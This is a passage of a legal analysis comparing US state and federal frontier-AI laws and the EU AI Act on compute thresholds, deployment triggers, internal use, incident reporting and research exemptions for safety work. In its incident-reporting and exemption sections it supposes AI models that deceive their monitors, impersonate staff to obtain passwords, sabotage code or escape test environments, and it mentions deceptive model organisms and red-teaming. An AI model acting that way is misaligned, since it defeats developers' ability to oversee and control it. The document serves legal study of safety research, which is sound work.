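SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* analyses a version in which fine-tuning a model above the main thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million would have created a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

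The table applies the different tests to four projects. It assumes that the starting models above 10^26 also passed SB 1047's cost test.

| Compute in the starting model | Compute added | Over the EU's one-third line? | Over SB 1047's fine-tuning line? | Frontier developer if compute is inherited? | Frontier developer on own compute only? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 × 10^23 | 4.8 × 10^18 | No | No | No | No |
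| 1.2 × 10^26 | 10^21 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 6 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | Yes | No, because the starting model isn't covered | Yes | No |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 4.5 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

For a starting model trained with just over 10^26 operations, the European threshold of a third of the original compute is close to SB 1047's fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25, but the two diverge as models grow. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the European threshold is about 3.3 × 10^26, while SB 1047's would have stayed at 3 × 10^25, or 3% of the original compute. A fixed threshold is easier to check, because the modifier needs to know only its own compute and whether the starting model is covered. Either threshold would clearly have excluded the institute, which used 10^21 operations. SB 1047's threshold was workable, but California's legislature, which had passed that bill in 2024, left the threshold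 out of the law it enacted in 2025.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 also treated a model as a frontier model if its developer had distilled it from one and spent more than $5 million on compute. If an H100 chip costs $2 an hour and runs at half its peak speed, $5 million buys about 4.5 × 10^24 operations. The distillation example in the previous section would have cost much less, even including the compute used to generate the training text. The clause would therefore have covered a company that made a serious attempt to copy a frontier model, but not most academic distillation.

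The 2026 amendment removed the distillation clause. A distilled model is now covered only if it reaches 10^26 operations by the ordinary count, which few small models will. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) lists both fine-tuning and distillation among the ways around compute thresholds. But the amendment also removed a source of doubt for safety researchers, who often train small models on the outputs of large ones.

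### Revenue and spending tiers

A frontier developer's revenue determines how many duties apply to it. In all three states, a large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Legislators added a $100 million threshold to an earlier version of California's bill to avoid overburdening small start-ups, and later raised it to $500 million.

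The revenue doesn't have to come from AI. *More on SB 53* cites a count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. Very few of them will train a frontier model. But if a modifier inherited the original model's compute, a hospital group that fine-tuned the 1.2 × 10^26 model on its own records would become a large frontier developer and have to publish a catastrophic-risk framework. A safety institute doing the same work would be a frontier developer, but not a large one. The legislature seems unlikely to have intended this, which is another reason to prefer the narrower reading.

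The post also objects that low revenue doesn't make a company's dangerous model any safer. This is true. The best defence of the revenue test is that writing a framework and assessing catastrophic risks takes staff, and a company that can't pay them is likely to produce a document of little value. But revenue is a poor measure of resources in AI, where a start-up can raise billions of dollars from investors before it sells anything.

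The FRONTIER Act would measure spending as well. Both tests cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates:

| Tier under the FRONTIER Act | Gross revenue | AI-related development spending |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A developer must pass both tests to enter a tier. A company that earned $30 million a year and spent $500 million a year on AI would be small under the state laws but large under the federal bill. A company that had spent $3 billion and earned nothing would be small under both the state laws and the federal bill.

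The bill's definition of development spending includes money for "security, or evaluation" as well as training and fine-tuning. Suppose a company has earned $80 million over three years and spent $930 million on training. If it spends another $90 million on security and evaluation, its total rises to $1.02 billion and it becomes a large frontier developer. It then has to publish a framework, pay for an annual audit and register with the government. Fees for outside evaluators seem to count too, since the definition includes amounts "paid or incurred".

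The Commission takes the opposite approach to compute and leaves evaluation out. The incentive to cut safety spending is probably weak, because only companies close to the threshold could gain from cutting it, and most of those will soon pass the threshold anyway. Excluding safety work would also encourage companies to relabel development as evaluation, and the two are often hard to separate in a company's accounts. Still, a drafter who wanted to encourage evaluation could exclude payments to independent evaluators, which are easy to identify from invoices. The tiers don't apply to an evaluation company that has never trained a frontier model, however much it spends.

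### What a small frontier developer still owes

A safety institute that counted as a frontier developer would be a small one, and its duties in California would be modest. If it deployed its modified model, it would have to publish a transparency report with the institute's website and a way to contact it, as well as the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. An ordinary model card, the descriptive page that usually accompanies released weights, could contain all of this. Only large developers must include summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments.

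Other duties apply whether or not the institute releases anything. It would have to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It could not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. It could not retaliate against employees who report serious dangers, and would have to tell employees about their rights each year or keep a notice posted. These protections are for staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, which might include everyone at a six-person safety institute.

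California's civil penalty of up to $1 million applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones have duties under the statute but no matching fine, although an employee who suffered retaliation could still sue. New York's fines, which can reach $3 million for repeat violations, may reach further, since Davis Wright Tremaine lists them among the provisions that apply to all frontier developers.

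The FRONTIER Act would expose a small developer to the most risk. Its penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies to any frontier developer, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. Incidents must be reported within 72 hours, and the bill counts losing control of a model as an incident even if nobody is hurt, whereas California's definition requires death or bodily injury. The bill also lacks California's wording about the compute a person "has used", so a small institute has more reason to want Congress to settle the inheritance question than to want California's legislature to do so.

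## Release, internal use and testing as triggers of legal duties

A company can train, test and use a frontier model internally without releasing it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a legal commentary, notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. Many of a developer's duties begin only when outsiders get access, so the definition of release determines how much safety work a developer can do before those duties apply. Other duties start earlier, and some depend on test results.

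### What "deploy" means

In all three states and in the federal FRONTIER Act bill, a developer deploys a frontier model by making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Each text excludes access given primarily for certain purposes. The table compares the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) with the others, including New York's 2025 definition, which the 2026 amendment replaced.

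| Text | Conduct that counts | Purposes excluded |
|---|---|---|
| California, enacted | Making the model available to a third party | "developing or evaluating the frontier model" |
| New York, as amended | Same | Same |
| Illinois, enacted | Same | "researching, developing, or evaluating the frontier model" |
| FRONTIER Act, bill | Same, in interstate or foreign commerce | "developing or evaluating such model" |
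| New York, 2025 version, repealed | Using the model, or making it foreseeably available to third parties | Training, developing or evaluating the model, evaluating "other frontier models", or complying with the law |

The word "researching" was already in the engrossed Illinois bill, and the Illinois General Assembly kept it in the enacted text.

A company's own staff are not a third party, so internal use is not deployment under any of the current texts. New York's first version would have counted internal use as deployment, so an engineer who used an unreleased model for ordinary office work would have deployed it.

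The exceptions in the New York State Senate's earlier text were broader in one respect, because they also covered using a model to evaluate other models. Safety researchers often use one model to attack or grade another. Suppose a developer lends an unreleased model to a laboratory, which uses it to red-team a competitor's model. On a literal reading, the loan is a deployment, because the current exceptions cover only work on the lent model itself.

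A developer must provide a transparency report only for a new or substantially modified frontier model, so lending out an unchanged model already on sale does not require one. The exceptions therefore matter mainly for unreleased models and special versions, such as those without safeguards.

### Four kinds of access

The exception in all four current texts covers an outside evaluator who gets access to an unreleased model two weeks before launch to test whether it would help someone make a pathogen. It applies whether the evaluator uses an API or a copy of the weights, and whether or not the developer pays for the work.

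Interpretability research is harder to classify. If the developer's own team studies the weights, no third party is involved. If the developer lends the weights to an outside team to look for signs of deception, that team is evaluating the model. But if the outside team only wants to know how the model does arithmetic, it is doing research on the model, which Illinois explicitly excludes. In California and New York, the developer would have to argue that "evaluating" includes examining how a model works, or that the findings will help to develop the model.

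Those arguments would probably succeed, since a public transparency report has little purpose when only five researchers have the model. An opponent could reply that Illinois added a word because the other two laws didn't cover research. This is weak evidence of what California's legislature meant, because California passed its law first. Still, a cautious lawyer could tell the developer to wait until launch to share the model, and the researchers would lose those months.

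Public posting is the type of release least likely to fit the exception. If a frontier developer fine-tunes its own model to deceive people and posts the weights so that others can repeat the experiment, anyone can download them for any purpose. The developer would then find it difficult to show that evaluation is the primary purpose. It would have a better argument in Illinois if it gave the weights only to approved researchers under a research-only licence. Otherwise it should assume that it has to file a report. An institute that isn't a frontier developer doesn't have to file one, however it publishes.

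The US House bill is stricter about weights, because releasing them can count as a "substantial modification" if the release makes a catastrophic-risk assessment necessary. A developer that had sold access to a model for a year and then gave researchers the weights could owe a second report, even though the model had not changed. The exception for evaluation would still apply if testing was the primary purpose.

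Some access serves both testing and business. For example, a bank might receive an unreleased model for six weeks, report faults to the developer and meanwhile use the model to answer customers. None of the texts defines "primary", so a court would probably look at the contract, the fee, how much of the use was testing and whether access ended when the tests did. If most of the use is customer service, the developer has deployed the model. A security firm that uses an unreleased model to find flaws in its own software also fits the exception poorly, because it is testing the software rather than the model. A developer can make its position clearer by signing separate agreements for testing and commercial use.

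The FRONTIER Act lets a developer whose deployment is confidential for security reasons send the report to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and publish it later. The state laws don't allow this delay, but they let developers redact published material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

### The European triggers and outside testers

Under the EU AI Act, a provider places a model or system on the market by first supplying it on the Union market for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for payment or free of charge. The term "putting into service" includes a provider's own use in the Union, but it applies only to systems, not models.

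Neither definition mentions evaluation. The definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced with the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Recital 97*, does exclude models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". That exclusion ends once a model is placed on the market, so it doesn't settle whether giving a model to a tester counts as placing it on the market.

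Giving a model to a tester to find its faults probably doesn't count as placing it on the market, because the tester is taking part in its development and isn't a customer. In its published answers on the Act, the European Commission says that research, development and prototyping before release are outside the rules.

EU law is stricter about mixed access because its market definitions have no "primary purpose" test. If the bank in the earlier example were in Frankfurt, the developer would be supplying the model commercially, even if it charged nothing and the bank spent most of its time testing.

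Whether publicly posting a research model triggers duties under the Act depends largely on what counts as commercial activity, which the Act doesn't define. Pistillo looks to the Commission's Blue Guide, a manual on EU product rules, which describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context. Under the guide, whether a nonprofit's activity is commercial is decided case by case, based on how regularly it supplies the product, what the product is and what the nonprofit intends. A university group that posts one deceptive model alongside a paper has a good argument that it isn't engaged in commercial activity, much stronger than that of an AI company that regularly posts models.

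### Whether internal use counts in Europe

Models in internal use can be riskier than the versions that customers get. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" models, which are meant to comply with any request, and may let internal systems change code or start training runs. The AI Act doesn't mention internal deployment by name. Pistillo argues that it covers much of it anyway:

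1. The Act applies to providers who put AI systems into service in the Union, including for their own use.
2. Its definition of an AI system makes no distinction between internal and external systems. A company that gives its staff in Dublin an in-house coding agent has therefore put a system into service.
3. To get useful work from a general-purpose model, a company normally connects it to tools, data and permissions, which makes it part of a system.
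4. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
5. The company therefore owes the duties for general-purpose models, even if no customer has seen the model.

Without Recital 97, covering a coding agent for engineers as an AI system would add few duties, because the Act's heaviest duties for systems apply only to high-risk ones, and such an agent usually isn't high-risk.

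Pistillo also describes ways the Act can apply that don't depend on the company being a provider in the Union. The Act covers anyone established or located in the Union who uses an AI system under their own authority, and it covers foreign providers and users if the system's output is used in the Union. A company running a research agent in California could therefore come under the Act if its staff in Paris used the results.

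The text of Article 2 is the most obvious obstacle to applying the Act to general-purpose models in internal use. It covers providers who place systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. The legislators may well have left out models in internal use on purpose. Pistillo replies that it would be odd for the Act to cover internal systems built on narrow, weaker models but not those built on the most capable ones.

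The argument also relies heavily on a recital, which explains a law but is not one of its operative provisions. The EU's Court of Justice allows a recital to clarify a rule but not to depart from it. Pistillo uses this principle to discount a different recital, on research, that seems broader than the article it accompanies. The principle is also a problem for the argument from Recital 97, because "placing on the market" doesn't naturally describe giving a tool to one's own employees. Pistillo concedes that reading the term this broadly could erase most of the difference between the two triggers.

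Recital 97, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also makes an exception to the model duties when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The next sentence limits this exception, since models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". This supports Pistillo's view for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, although a company could answer that no obligation is relevant until the model reaches the market. The Commission's guidelines add a little more support, because their examples of placing a model on the market include use for internal processes.

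The argument is fairly strong for a frontier company whose European engineers use an unreleased model every day to build its products, but weak for most safety experiments. Even on Pistillo's account, a model stays outside the Act until it is released or becomes part of a system in service, so an interpretability team that loads only the weights and records activations would not trigger any duties under the Act. An automated red-teaming agent that the company runs daily is closer to a system in service, and the company might need the exemption for scientific research in Article 2(6). *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the same argument by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls it an open question whether the Act applies to internal deployment.

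### American duties that begin before release

The American states regulate internal use directly, but only for large developers. In its safety framework, a large developer must explain how it reviews risks before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The framework must also cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

Kwon and Casper point out that the California and New York laws don't define "extensively", and the Illinois law doesn't either. Three researchers testing a model for a week are presumably not using it extensively, while a thousand engineers writing code with it presumably are. Each developer has to choose its own threshold between those extremes.

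The FRONTIER Act leaves out "extensively". A developer's framework would have to cover how it uses risk assessment results to decide whether to use a model internally at all. Taken literally, this is circular, because the developer has to run the model to assess it. The Under Secretary would write the detailed requirements and could fix this by separating testing from other internal use.

Large developers must also send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. In California, the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services. Safety teams will write many of these assessments. If a team tests whether an in-house coding agent would sabotage the company's software, and the sabotage could be catastrophic, the result belongs in the next summary. The agencies must restrict access to the summaries.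 Kwon and Casper note that the laws don't require developers to hand over the underlying evaluation data.

The filing rules apply even earlier. New York and Illinois require a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it "develops" or "operates" a frontier model in the state, as well as before it deploys one. The exception for evaluation is part of the definition of "deploy", and neither law defines the other two terms. If one red-teamer in Chicago runs an unreleased model for a Californian company, the company is probably operating the model partly in Illinois and has to file before the test.

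This is a small burden, because one statement covers the whole company and the researcher doesn't have to register each experiment. Kwon and Casper observe that New York's register identifies the developers but not their internal systems.

An outside evaluator doesn't have to file, because the duty applies only to large frontier developers. But the penalty clauses in the New York State Senate's text and the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill cover "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a filing, and neither text defines "large frontier model". The missing filing must still be one "required by this section", which should protect anyone who had no duty to file. The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by penalising only large frontier developers. It would fine them $10,000 a day, ten times the state figure, but would give a newly large developer 90 days to file.

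### Which test results are reportable incidents

All four American texts require frontier developers of any size to report a "critical safety incident", and all four list the same kinds: unauthorised access to a model's weights (including changing or stealing them), harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control of a model, and certain kinds of deception by a model. The state texts count an incident involving weights or loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, but the FRONTIER Act has no such condition.

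A model's behavior meets the definition of deception only if the model uses deceptive techniques "against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The table applies the definitions to some results that safety researchers might get with a frontier model.

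| Result | California, New York, Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| A model deceives its monitor in a test designed to see whether it would | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| A model deceives its monitor during an ordinary coding test | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same |
| Staff find such deception in the logs of everyday internal use | Same | Same |
| A contractor takes the weights home without permission | Reportable only if someone dies or is injured | Reportable |
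| A model escapes a test environment and runs on an outside server | Reportable as loss of control only if someone dies or is injured | Probably reportable as loss of control |
| A red team copies the weights in a security drill that the developer approved | Not reportable | Not reportable |

Deception found by accident is therefore reportable even if it happens during an evaluation, such as a coding test, that was not designed to elicit it. Researchers usually then build a new test to reproduce the behaviour. The exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception covers what the model does in the new test, but the developer still has to consider reporting the original event.

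The phrase "this behavior" could cause disputes. Suppose a team designs a test to see whether a model will disable its logging, and the model instead impersonates an employee to get a password. The exception applies if "this behavior" means deception in general, but not if it means the particular trick the team was looking for. The broader reading makes more sense, because people design adversarial tests partly to find tricks they haven't thought of.

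Many accidental findings will not meet the last condition. Catastrophic risk means a material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Lying about having run a software test doesn't by itself show that a model poses such a risk, but hiding its actions from the system meant to stop it from attacking other computers may well do so. The developer has to judge this quickly, because in New York and Illinois the 72 hours can start once it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

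Interpretability findings alone will seldom be reportable. A researcher may find a pattern in a model's activations that usually accompanies deception, but the definition requires the model to have used deceptive techniques. Test models built to deceive should rarely be reportable either. Most are far too small to be frontier models, and the exception covers a large one that deceives its monitors in a planned experiment. The exception would no longer apply if someone mistakenly used the deceptive version for ordinary work.

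The exception covers only deception, and this limit matters most under the FRONTIER Act. If a model escapes during a test of whether it can, the developer may have to report a loss of control, even if it shuts the model down within minutes and nobody is hurt. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a team that runs such tests would want a regulation stating that an escape into another contained environment doesn't count. Written permission is the best protection for researchers who work with model weights. Copying or modifying weights with permission isn't unauthorised access, but a researcher who exceeds the agreed terms could create a federal incident without harming anyone.

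Outside testers have no duty to report what they find, although each state and the federal bill provide for reports from the public. The definition also seems to exclude deception aimed only at an outside tester's own safeguards, because it concerns the developer's controls. In New York, all frontier developers must report incidents, but the clause on fines applies only to large ones.

Without the exception for elicited deception, a developer might have to file a report whenever a red team succeeded in eliciting it, and could file fewer reports by testing less. But some of the most worrying evidence about a model comes from tests designed to draw out its worst behaviour, and the exception means that regulators won't receive that evidence as incident reports. A large developer's results may appear in its summaries on internal use or, once it deploys the model, in its transparency report, but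 no state requires a small developer to disclose its results.

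## Research exemptions in EU and US law

Much safety work stays outside AI laws because nobody releases the model, but some laws also exempt research explicitly. The EU AI Act's exemptions depend on what a model is for and whether anyone has released it, so a company and a charity can both qualify. New York exempts research only when a college or university does it. California and Illinois have no general research exemption, only the exceptions in their definitions of deployment.

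### Models built only for science

Article 2(6) exempts a system or model from the AI Act if someone "specifically developed" it for scientific research and development and put it into service for that "sole purpose". Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the 2026 amendment kept this wording.

The exemption therefore covers a model only if it was built for research and is used only for research. A university group that trains a small model to hide its mistakes, then studies it on the group's own servers, meets both conditions. If the group instead subscribes to a commercial chatbot and tries to make it lie, the exemption doesn't apply, because a company built the chatbot for paying customers. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about a commercial tool that a university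 uses only for research, according to *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, a summary on the website HealthManagement. Recital 25, as reproduced by the AI Act Explorer, also keeps "any other AI system" used for research within the Act.

Most red-teaming and evaluation therefore falls outside Article 2(6). This has little effect on researchers, because they are only users of the chatbot, and the Act gives users few duties unless the system is high-risk or produces certain content, such as deepfakes.

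Fine-tuned open-weight models are harder to classify because a company trained the original for general use, but researchers altered the copy only for an experiment. If fine-tuning counts as developing a model, the researchers developed the copy for science and can claim the exemption. If the change is too small to count as development, they are probably not the model's provider under the Commission's one-third rule, so they don't need the exemption.

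*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) raises the possibility that a system built for research might be exempt even if the model inside it is not, because Article 2(6) refers to systems "or" models. A program that sends thousands of attacks to a commercial model and scores the replies would be such a system.

The exemption also covers a model's output. This helps researchers outside the EU, because the Act can otherwise apply to their systems when the output is used there. For example, an American group can send transcripts from its deceptive test model to colleagues in Paris without bringing the model under the Act.

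### Which research is scientific

The Act doesn't define scientific research and development, though Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research. Pistillo looks for a definition in REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, which distinguishes the same two kinds of research. Under REACH, scientific research means experiments or analysis under controlled conditions, using less than a tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research means work related to developing a product or improving a substance, such as scaling up production in a pilot plant.

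Pistillo takes two criteria from these definitions, scale and purpose. Model organisms do well on both because they are usually small and contained, and researchers build them to find out whether a failure can happen. Pistillo tentatively puts models trained for interpretability in the same group. One example is a set of models with a GPT-2-like architecture that OpenAI trained with most of the weights forced to zero, to make their computations easier to follow. By contrast, Pistillo classes reinforcement-learning methods that patch vulnerabilities in current AI systems as product-oriented.

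Scale is the weaker criterion. Article 2(6) mentions purpose but not size, and Pistillo concedes that scientific projects can be very large, as with the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. Gemma Scope, the interpretability project described earlier, looks industrial by the standard of a chemistry laboratory, but its aim was to help people understand models.

Pistillo, crediting the legal scholar Michèle Finck, also considers the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Its Recital 159 calls for a broad interpretation of scientific research that includes technological development, applied research and privately funded research. Much corporate safety work would count as scientific under that definition. But the AI Act, like REACH, separates science from product development, whereas the GDPR counts technological development as science. REACH is therefore probably the closer parallel, though a court could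 draw on either law or neither.

A generous definition of research may also have less effect than expected. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025) argue in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation* that the GDPR's research provisions have seldom worked well because their safeguards often became bureaucratic hurdles, especially for smaller institutions.

Recital 109 adds to the uncertainty. It would free people who "develop or use" general-purpose models for scientific research from the duties of model providers, though it encourages them to comply voluntarily. But Article 2(6) requires both development and use to be scientific. Pistillo doubts that the recital can be taken literally, since a recital can't override an article. The conflict seldom matters to researchers who only use a model, because they don't have a provider's duties anyway. It could matter to a nonprofit that trained a general-purpose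 model from scratch and published it.

### Work before release

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Unlike Article 2(6), it doesn't require the work to be scientific, and it applies even if the developer plans to sell the result. A company's red team can therefore test the next commercial model under this exemption.

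In an example that suits safety research, the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, state that a team may experiment during development with techniques that could count as illegal manipulation in a consumer product. The Commission considers such early experiments essential for ensuring that systems are safe before release.

Article 2(8) may not add anything to the Act. A provider's duties normally begin when it places a model on the market or puts a system into service, so earlier work would usually be outside the Act anyway. Pistillo treats the clause as restating the Act's scope, and the European Commission describes it as in line with the Act's "market-based logic".

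A company might cite Article 2(8) to avoid duties that start before release, such as the duty to notify the Commission when it learns that a model will pass 10^25 operations. This would probably fail, because legislators wrote that duty to apply at that stage, and reading Article 2(8) as a general exclusion for development would defeat it. Article 2(8) is probably useful mainly as reassurance, because a researcher can point to one sentence instead of working through several definitions.

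The exclusion ends when the developer releases the model or system, or starts using the system in-house for its intended purpose. If a company tests a new version after releasing the old one, the exclusion should still cover work on the new version. It no longer covers tests of the released version, but those tests don't add to the company's existing duties as a provider.

### Testing in real-world conditions

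Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

In the Commission's example, a municipality wants to try facial recognition in the streets during carnival and recruits volunteers for the system to identify. The volunteers' agreement doesn't exempt the test. The municipality must comply with all the requirements for such systems unless it uses a regulatory sandbox (a scheme in which officials supervise trials) or follows the Act's special procedure for real-world tests. That procedure involves a testing plan, official approval and the participants' informed consent.

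The line is less clear when nobody sees the results. Meszaros and colleagues discuss a hospital system that runs in "silent mode", collecting live patient data without showing its results to doctors. This may still count as testing the system for its intended purpose. A purely technical check, such as whether the software can connect to the hospital's network, probably stays within the development phase.

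Safety researchers could face the same problem when testing a hiring system. They have a good argument that they are working in a laboratory if they run the system on their own computers with last year's anonymised applications, but a much weaker one if they connect it to an employer's live applications and only record its rankings. Most red-teaming of chatbots carries less legal risk, because the special procedure is for high-risk systems, and trying to make a chatbot misbehave isn't a test of its intended purpose.

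### Publishing a research model

Safety researchers often want to post their models so that others can check the results. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, warn machine-learning researchers that this ordinary step could make them providers, with the same obligations as companies such as Meta or Google. Their argument has four steps:

1. Article 2(6) refers to putting a model into service but not to placing it on the market.
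2. Posting a model on a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face may place it on the market, even if downloads are free.
3. Article 2(8) stops applying at that moment.
4. A researcher who publishes may therefore have no exemption left.

Wernick and Meding cite maximum fines of €35 million for prohibited practices and €15 million for breaches of certain high-risk rules. They note that these fines can apply to public bodies such as universities.

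Wernick and Meding also ask whether posting a model is part of research. Using the Oxford dictionary's definition of research as "systematic investigation", they suggest that the investigation may be over before the upload. This argument is weak because other researchers need the model to check the findings, and major conferences encourage authors to release their models, as Wernick and Meding acknowledge.

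The best reply to the warning is that academic publication usually isn't "commercial activity". Wernick and Meding argue that the term includes professional work, since the Act separately exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. But that exemption applies to users, while the market definition covers supply and uses the word "commercial".

Most published model organisms also avoid this risk because of the one-third rule and the 10^23 threshold in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which appeared shortly after Wernick and Meding's warning. Their concern remains serious for researchers who train a large general-purpose model from scratch or publish a complete high-risk system. For example, if a team posts a working recruitment tool to demonstrate how it discriminates, someone could download it and use it on real applicants, so the team can't assume that its academic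 motive will exempt the tool.

The EU AI Act exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the transparency rules. An open-source licence also doesn't remove the main duties that apply to models with systemic risk.

Wernick and Meding advise researchers to publish a model rather than a complete system, because the high-risk duties apply to systems. They also suggest stating that the model is only for scientific research and requiring users to agree to that condition. They concede that these precautions work poorly for general-purpose models and may fail if the risks are obvious. A disclaimer therefore may not protect a group that removes the refusals from a capable model and posts the weights.

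### Research on prohibited practices

The EU AI Act bans certain AI practices, including harmful manipulation through subliminal or deceptive techniques. Wernick and Meding argue that the research exemptions don't cover these practices, so even an in-house experiment involving them could be illegal.

The Commission disagrees. Its guidelines cite research into how people respond to "AI-driven subliminal or deceptive stimuli" as work that Article 2(6) permits despite the ban. The Commission's reading fits the text better, because Article 2(6) exempts qualifying systems from the whole Act, including its bans. A team that builds a chatbot to study whether it can manipulate volunteers therefore has unusually direct official support, though it must still follow data protection law and recognised ethical standards for research.

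### When a research model becomes a product

Meszaros and colleagues ask whether a research model that proves commercially valuable loses its exemption retroactively, or whether nobody may ever use it outside research. The question would arise if a nonprofit trained a model to detect deliberately planted flaws in code, used it only for experiments, and then received an offer for it from a software company.

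Retroactive loss of the exemption would turn lawful research into a breach because of a later decision, perhaps by someone else. A permanent ban on reuse would keep useful safety tools off the market without protecting anyone. The sensible reading is that the Act starts to apply when someone supplies the model for the new purpose. Recital 25 sets out that rule for systems that result from research before release, and nothing suggests that legislators wanted a harsher one for scientific models.

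Complying at that point may be difficult. A provider of a general-purpose model has to document its training, and a provider of a high-risk system has to explain its data and design choices. Bizzaro and Napolitano ask whether someone must check a trained model back to its origin, which they consider practically impossible. A small laboratory that wants to keep the option of commercial use should record its training data and tests from the start, even though the exemption doesn't require it to.

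The law is also unclear on the reverse case, in which a company builds a system for clinics and later restricts it to research. Read literally, Article 2(6) requires research to have been the sole purpose throughout development, because the exemption depends on why the company developed the system as well as how people use it.

### Company safety teams and "sole purpose"

Article 2(6) does not exclude companies. According to Wernick and Meding, commentators have accepted that a corporate research unit such as Google Health could qualify for the exemption in some circumstances. A company's safety team would have difficulty qualifying because its findings usually improve something the company sells.

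A team at a company might train a deceptive model to learn whether standard safety training removes the deception. The model has no commercial use, but the company may change its training methods based on the results. Pistillo recognises this as a problem because general findings often contribute to later models.

The exemption should still apply because Article 2(6) concerns the model's purpose, and this model exists only for the experiment. If any eventual commercial benefit disqualified a model, universities would lose the exemption too, because companies adopt methods from their papers.

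If the team builds an automated system that attacks every new version of the company's chatbot and turns the successful attacks into training data, Article 2(6) doesn't exempt that system, because it is part of the production process and research is not its sole purpose. It resembles Pistillo's example of methods that patch vulnerabilities in current systems. An interpretability team that studies the chatbot can't use Article 2(6) either, because the company developed the chatbot to sell.

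In both cases, Article 2(8) covers testing an unreleased chatbot, but it is less certain to cover the automated attacker, which may already count as a system in service.

A company can easily show that it trained a model organism solely for science if it trained the model to answer a written research question, kept it off production systems and deleted it afterwards. It will struggle to argue this if the model later generates training data for its chatbot.

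### The arbitrage objection

Some critics worry that the exemptions are too easy to exploit. While the Act was still a proposal, Liane Colonna, a law scholar at Stockholm University, raised the possibility of "regulatory arbitrage", in which organisations arrange their work to fall under the lighter rule. According to *The AI Act’s Research Exemption* (2023), Aalborg University's announcement of a seminar on her paper, her argument starts from the point that modern research often involves many public and private bodies, and that the proposed exemption failed to account for this.

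A company might fund a university laboratory to develop a model under the research exemption and then take it over. The HealthManagement summary lists other possible tactics, such as running a system offshore, adding live data to a simulation, splitting a model across several systems and collecting data silently on site.

Claiming the research exemption has limited benefit for a model that the company eventually sells, because the Act applies when the model reaches the market. The company avoids some earlier duties but not the main ones. Exploiting the exemption is more worrying when the model is only ever used internally. A company could describe its most capable model as a scientific instrument and use it for years to design commercial models. Pistillo's narrow reading of "scientific" would prevent this, because that research would be product-oriented.

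A strict reading of "sole purpose" also has drawbacks. Meszaros and colleagues point out that public funders often require researchers to share findings with industry, and sometimes fund a project only if a company joins it. If such conditions were enough to fail the test, a university experiment could lose the exemption because of its grant terms. Judging the model's purpose, rather than every partner's interests, would avoid this. A company partner could read the results and pay for the work, but the exemption would end once the company used the model in its business.

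### The Commission's promised guidance

The European Commission has promised to explain how to apply the AI Act's research exemptions, Articles 2(6) and 2(8), in practice. Its *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* said that stakeholders had asked for this and that it would be "a priority". Interoperable Europe's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act through clear guidance* (2026), a notice on an official EU site, reported the requests on January 30.

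The guidance doesn't appear to have come out by early December 2026, although the Commission has published other documents from the same programme. It published draft guidelines on high-risk systems on May 19 (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system*, 2026) and final guidelines on transparency in July (SCL, *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations*, 2026).

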